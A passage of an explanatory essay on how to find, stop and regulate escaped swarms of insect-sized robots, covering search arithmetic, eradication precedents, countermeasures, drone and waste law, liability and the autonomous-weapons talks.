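A robot's electronics could make it easier to find. *Multitone harmonic radar* (2013) explains that when radio waves hit a semiconductor, some of the energy comes back at frequencies that were not in the original signal, which does not happen with natural clutter. But the range is short. Microwaves & RF's *Harmonic Radars Search for Hidden Devices* describes a portable detector that found a semiconductor target 1.85 centimetres square at a little over half a metre, so someone could use it to search a lawn but not a valley.

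Radar can track an insect much further if the insect carries an antenna. Biologists have glued tags weighing a few milligrams, each a diode with a fine wire, to bees and followed them for hundreds of metres over open ground. Building the same tag into every robotic pollinator may be the most useful thing a designer could do to help people find escaped ones. The tag needs no battery, so it would still work after the robot had failed, although trees and tall grass would block the signal.

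### What a search leaves behind

If a larger grower lost 100,000 robots over one square kilometre, a person searching one-metre-wide strips would have to walk 1,000 kilometres to cover the whole area. That would take 1,000 hours at a careful one kilometre an hour. If each search found 90 per cent of the robots still there, two searches would find 99 per cent and leave 1,000 robots behind.

The next two columns apply if every robot is equally easy to find. The last two apply if a tenth of the robots are in hedges, gutters and treetops, where a search finds only 5 per cent of them.

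| Search | Found, all easy | Left | Found, a tenth hidden | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 81,500 | 18,500 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,575 | 9,925 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 1,261 | 8,664 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 510 | 8,154 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 415 | 7,739 |

In the easy case, the first search finds 90 robots an hour, and the fifth takes 111 hours to find each one. In the harder case, it takes 45 searches to reduce the number of robots left to 1,000. The first three searches catch similar numbers in both cases, so a falling catch is poor evidence that few robots remain. Finding none is not much better evidence, because if ten hidden robots are left and each has a 5 per cent chance of being found, a search has a 60 per cent chance of missing them all.

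The grower knows how many robots went out and can work out how many are missing, but can't tell from the count how many of those still work. Robots that can still fly may also move onto ground that people have already searched.

### How insect campaigns reached zero

Insect eradication campaigns face the same problem, and the successful ones did not rely on searching harder. In the early 1960s, American scientists cleared the Pacific island of Rota of the oriental fruit fly by dropping small squares of fibreboard soaked in insecticide and a scent that strongly attracts male flies. The scent drew in even the flies that searchers would have missed.

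Officials in Washington State confirmed the northern giant hornet there in December 2019. They tied radio tags to captured hornets and followed one to its nest in October 2020, then destroyed three more nests in 2021. They declared the hornet eradicated in December 2024, after three years without a confirmed sighting. It took five years to destroy four known nests and be reasonably sure there were no others.

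The campaign against the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, used sterile males instead. Aircraft released huge numbers of them, and females that mated with them laid eggs that did not hatch. Suppose there are a million wild flies and nine million sterile ones, and each wild generation would otherwise just replace itself. Only a tenth of the matings are fertile, so the next generation has 100,000 wild flies. If the releases continue at the same rate, the second has about 1,100 and the third probably has none. The method becomes more effective as the flies become rarer, whereas a search becomes less effective. The releases cleared the United States of screwworms by the early 1980s, but the fly had spread back as far as Mexico by late 2024.

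Robots don't mate, so sterile males have no direct equivalent. But robots in a swarm may approach one another, and the e-pucks that stayed close to a stranded neighbour suggest that a decoy could hold some of them in place. Lures are easier to adapt, because a manufacturer already knows what its robots are programmed to look for, whereas scientists had to discover what attracts fruit flies.

The grower also has an easier target than a campaign to eradicate fruit flies, which can recover within a few generations if 1 per cent survive. The robot pollinators do not reproduce, so if 1 per cent are left, that is a thousand robots, and the number will fall over time. Stopping at 99 per cent is reasonable unless a thousand robots can still do serious harm.

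### Ways to stop them

**Jamming** drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Gong and colleagues describe a British system that can detect a drone, jam it and force it to land within 15 seconds. But jamming wouldn't stop a robot that has already lost its link and carried on, and it would block the order to return from reaching any robots that can still receive it. It should bring down a robot that flies only while it receives a permission signal. Jamming can also disrupt other people's radios, and *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* notes that local laws often forbid it.

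**High-power microwaves** act directly on a robot's electronics, so they don't depend on it having a radio link. On 26 August 2025, the Californian company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas system at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. According to Epirus (2025), the system disabled all 61 drones flown against it, 49 of them with a single pulse. In another test, it brought down one of two drones flying close together and left the other unaffected.

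That is impressive, but it comes from the manufacturer's account of an event the company staged for invited guests, and the account gives no range. Unmanned Airspace reports that Axios said it was the only news outlet invited. Nobody seems to have published a test on an insect-scale robot, whose short wires might pick up less of the energy. The operator would also need to know where to point the beam, and robots scattered through trees and grass offer no single target.

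Epirus' *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024) calls the system safe for people because its radiation is not ionising and software keeps the beam out of chosen zones. The grower would still have to consider the neighbours' cars, phones and irrigation controllers, and any bees in the beam.

Nets would catch robots too slowly in the open. If ten thousand robots are spread through the lowest ten metres of air over a square kilometre, there is one in every 1,000 cubic metres. A net with a mouth of one square metre, moving at 5 metres per second, would catch one about every 200 seconds, and would also catch many bees. Nets make more sense over a ventilation intake or a greenhouse door. An orchard's frost sprinklers might bring down more robots than a net would, but this too is untested.

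**Lures** look more promising. The grower could put out spare charging trays downwind at dusk, with their lamps on. The trays should hold the robots without charging them, because charging would help any that got away. Lures won't work if the robots' sensors have failed or the fault has changed what they look for. Lamps also attract moths and other insects, and imitation blossom would attract bees, so somebody would have to empty the traps often.

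**Cutting off power** works if the power comes from equipment that people control, such as trays, lamps or a transmitter. It doesn't work on solar robots outdoors. In a closed greenhouse, blackout screens would stop solar robots from recharging, but the battery of a robot in sleep mode can last for months.

### When to wait

Waiting costs nothing if the robots will stop before anyone can reach them. Roughly, the harm that an intervention prevents is

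B = f × N × h × (T − t)

where N is the number of active robots, h is the harm each does per hour, T is the time until they would stop by themselves, t is the time the intervention takes to start working, and f is the share of robots it stops. If t is longer than T, the intervention prevents nothing. Otherwise, it is worthwhile only if B is greater than the harm done by its side effects.

Today's batteries last four minutes, so a crew that arrives after half an hour would only have to pick up the stopped robots and would not need a microwave weapon. Even if robotic pollinators could run for a whole afternoon, the sensible response would be to warn the neighbours, put out the trays and wait.

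If solar robots keep working for 60 days, however, lures that start working after two days and catch 80 per cent of them would prevent about 77 per cent of the harm. Lures that started after 30 days would prevent 40 per cent at best, and probably much less, because many robots would have drifted out of reach by then. An owner who intervenes should therefore do so in the first hours or days, while the robots are still close together.

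Neither waiting nor intervening works well if the robots recharge themselves, transmit nothing, ignore every lure and can do serious harm in small numbers. Solar-powered pollinators might meet the first three conditions, but a thousand of them left in the countryside would mostly be a nuisance. A thousand armed robots would be dangerous, and a few working replicators missed by a search could rebuild the population. The owner of armed robots would have to keep people out of the area until the last weapon was harmless, with no reliable way of knowing when that was.

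## Do present rules cover machines this small?

On paper, drone law in the United States and the European Union covers flying robots of any size, because neither sets a minimum weight for an unmanned aircraft. That includes the grower's pollinator when it flies outdoors, but not the microscopic swimmer built in Pennsylvania and Michigan, which never flies. Flights inside a closed greenhouse are also exempt from both sets of rules, but the exemption ends if someone leaves the door open.

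### The 250-gram line

Both sets of rules are looser for drones under about 250 grams, because a light drone does little damage when it hits someone. The rules that still apply depend on who is flying and why. In the table, "remote identification" means that the drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio.

| Duty | US hobby flight, up to 250 g | US commercial flight, any weight | EU "open" category, under 250 g | EU "specific" category, any weight |
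|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Every aircraft | The operator, if the drone has a camera and isn't a toy | The operator |
| Remote identification | None | Yes | None | Yes |
| Competence | Short online test | Pilot's certificate | Knowing the manual | Set case by case |

The grower runs a business, so in the United States the commercial rules in the second column apply. Registration costs five dollars per aircraft, or $50,000 for the swarm. The grower would have to mark each robot with its number, and each robot would have to broadcast its position. Add-on transmitters weigh grams, which is more than a pollinator could lift, so the grower would need an exemption before the first flight.

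University engineers will probably be the first to fly such robots outdoors, and since 2018 US law has let universities fly drones for teaching and research under the easier hobby rules. A laboratory could therefore release an unregistered one-gram robot that broadcasts nothing, while the operator of a brightly lit 725-gram show drone has to register it and make it report its position. Bluth argues that aviation rules assume people can detect an aircraft, and that rules for very small machines should instead rest on tracing them to an owner. The weight exemption makes the smallest machines harder to trace because it excuses them from registration. Britain lowered its main threshold to 100 grams in January 2026, which is still a thousand times the weight of a pollinator.

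Some duties apply at any weight. A hobbyist has to keep the aircraft in sight, and a person with normal eyesight loses sight of a one-centimetre object at about 35 metres. A US commercial pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one aircraft at a time, as in a light show. The EU doesn't allow autonomous flights in its open category, so the grower would have to apply for an authorisation in the specific category to release a swarm of ten thousand robots, even though each robot would be exempt if a person flew it alone.

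### Applying the standard risk assessment to the orchard

Applicants in Europe usually support their request with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities. The applicant first defines the operational volume, which is the airspace where the drones will fly plus a margin for correcting small deviations. A ground risk buffer surrounds this volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down there. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer and has to be protected from runaway drones. In the 2024 edition, this area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but never less than 5 kilometres or more than 35.

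Under the 2019 edition's stricter containment standard, the probability that a drone leaves the operational volume must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may carry it past the buffer. The 2024 edition instead has three levels of containment, which depend partly on the drone's size and on how many people are in the adjacent area. Giacomossi and colleagues took the much lower crash limit for their search drones from civil aviation's severity targets, not from SORA's containment figure. They did so because SORA calls for recognised airworthiness standards at their mission's risk level.

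One drone that just met the 2019 limit and flew eight hours a day would leave its volume about once in three and a half years. If each of the ten thousand pollinators just met it, the expected number of escapes in an hour of flying would be

10,000 robots × 1 hour × 10⁻⁴ per hour = 1

A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole swarm. A limit of one escape per 10,000 hours of swarm flight would require each robot to fail less than once in 100 million hours, and nobody could test for that before the blossom season ended.

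The ban on single failures is more useful. A misplaced geofence is one such failure, so a geofence alone would not pass. The one-minute battery could pass if the grower made the buffer 420 metres wide and kept the swarm in its trays whenever the wind exceeded 5 metres per second.

A solar-powered robot can't meet the standard in this way. If it drifted 2.4 kilometres a day, it would leave even a five-kilometre adjacent area on the third day. SORA assumes that the danger to others ends soon after a drone comes down, which is reasonable for a machine that stays where it lands.

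The method also leaves out most of the harm such a robot could do. It covers people struck on the ground and people aboard other aircraft, but excludes privacy and doesn't cover litter or animals that eat the robots. The 2024 edition puts any drone that weighs up to 250 grams and flies no faster than 25 metres per second in the lowest class of ground risk, even over a crowd. That is reasonable for the risk of impact, but the class doesn't reflect other dangers, such as a child swallowing a battery.

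So an authority can apply SORA to a robot lighter than a coin, but doing so would push the grower towards short-lived batteries. The authority would need a separate assessment of what happens to the robots afterwards.

### Lost robots as waste

Waste law might supply that assessment, but it isn't clear when a lost robot becomes waste. Governments already release electronics they don't expect to recover. The US National Weather Service has reported that people return fewer than a fifth of the roughly 75,000 instrument packs it sends up under balloons each year. It accepts those losses for the sake of its forecasts.

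American rules on military munitions are more exact. A fired shell becomes waste if it lands outside the range and nobody promptly retrieves it or makes it safe. A similar rule for the orchard might treat any robotic pollinator outside the fence as waste if the grower had not collected it by the following evening. This would at least settle who has to clean up.

European law requires producers of electronics to help pay for collecting their products as waste. The main target is to collect 65 per cent of the average weight sold over the previous three years. Robotic pollinators weigh so little that a supplier could lose every one it had made without changing a country's figure. The EU also limits lead to 0.1 per cent of any single material in electronics, but it has long exempted piezoelectric ceramics, used in many flapping wings, because engineers have few good substitutes. The exemption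 was meant for devices that people can take to a recycling centre, which is impossible once a robot is lost.

### When nobody knows whose robot it was

Suppose a robot scratches a motorcyclist's eye and could have come from any of three growers in the valley. The Supreme Court of California faced much the same problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction, and a pellet from one of their guns hit a companion in the eye. Nobody could tell whose pellet it was, so the court held both men liable unless one could prove that he hadn't fired it.

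That reasoning helps only if all three growers were careless. If two had counted their robots in at dusk and the third had not, the motorcyclist would first need evidence against the third. The manufacturer is easier to sue. A revised EU directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to goods placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But the motorcyclist would still have to show a defect, and a well-made robot that somebody released in a gale may not have one.

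Road traffic law offers a better precedent for injuries caused by robots whose owners are unknown. EU countries must have a body, usually funded by motor insurers, that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles. There seems to be no EU-wide equivalent for drones. A small levy on each robot sold could fund one, though careful growers would pay it as well as their careless neighbours. European law lets a public authority clean up environmental damage itself when it can't identify the operator, in which case taxpayers pay.

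### Ten thousand engineered bees

If the grower wanted to release genetically engineered bees instead of robots, EU law would require an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan and written consent first. It would also make the operator liable for certain kinds of environmental damage without proof of fault, which it doesn't do for robots as such.

In a well-known American case, the British company Oxitec released mosquitoes whose female offspring die young unless they get tetracycline, an antibiotic. The US Environmental Protection Agency allowed trial releases in 2020, and Oxitec also needed state approval before it began in the Florida Keys in 2021. The permit required monitoring and let the agency cancel the trial. It also banned releases within 500 metres of places where the mosquitoes might find tetracycline, including sewage works and commercial apple orchards, where growers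 sometimes spray antibiotics.

That last condition is a good model for robots. The agency asked what the mosquitoes depended on and looked for places nearby where they might find it. An authority could ask the same about a robotic pollinator that charges only in a certain type of tray, and ban releases near another orchard with compatible trays.

The full process would be excessive for machines that can't breed, but the gap between the two regimes is wider than this difference justifies. An aviation authority might approve a swarm without any environmental agency considering how long the robots would last or what might eat them.

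### What the weapons talks produced

Countries negotiate rules for armed robots mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also sets the landmine standard. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

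The experts already have a text to work from. The most detailed public version of its limits is a draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. States should also:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself
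- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter
- make sure that it can't significantly change its mission without a person's involvement
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.

The draft's limits on duration and number of attacks would restrict T and m in the damage formula taken from Scharre's argument. The draft mentions the scale of the operation but doesn't explicitly limit N, the number of weapons, which is what makes a swarm different. Unlike the rules on scattered mines, it also gives no figures. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that relied entirely on a stop command would comply, even as part of a very large swarm.

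The final text, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, is weaker in several respects. It was not yet public two days later, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed, including references to design and development, predictability, reliability and traceability. The list doesn't include limits on time and area or the duty to deactivate, which is some evidence that they survived in some form. The chair's statement that the text still specifies how people are to exercise control, reported in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also suggests this. But Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs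 at the last minute.

Two of the known cuts matter for accidents. One removed any mention of design, which makes the text a poor way to require a self-deactivation mechanism, since that has to be part of the design. The other narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict, so these provisions would probably not apply to a swarm that escaped from a test range in peacetime.

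Small size alone does not exempt a weapon from the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the evening of the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose. It would cover an insect-scale robot that could choose and attack targets by itself, but not the grower's pollinators, because they carry no weapon.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Both additions to the present rules would make a lost weapon less dangerous to passers-by. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. The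 argument is even stronger for a lost weapon, because nobody can call off its attack if the passengers have changed.

### Write the rules now, or wait?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law applies and each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Turkey doesn't want the experts' text to become the basis of a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch, however, counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the convention's members. The talks' Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in the same Straits Times report that technology would overtake governments that waited.

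Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but an attack's legality depends on what people decided, and few rules cover how soon a lost weapon must deactivate. The mine rules show that states can agree on a time limit. Agreeing on one for armed swarms would be easier before armies have bought large stocks of them.

The case for waiting is stronger for civilian robots. Nobody sells a free-flying pollinator, today's best robots fly for minutes, and regulators can already refuse a waiver or an authorisation. Bluth, who wants new rules, warns that treating flying robots, scattered sensors and medical microrobots as one category risks overstating what they can do and how urgently they need regulating. Detailed rules based on the prototypes of 2026 could easily require parts that don't suit later robots.

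A narrow change to the weight exemption would avoid most of that risk. Authorities could withdraw it from anyone who releases more than, say, a hundred free-flying robots at once, and from any robot that can recharge outdoors without its owner's help. A student with one battery-powered prototype would still be exempt, but a laboratory testing a solar-powered swarm would have to explain beforehand how every robot will stop.
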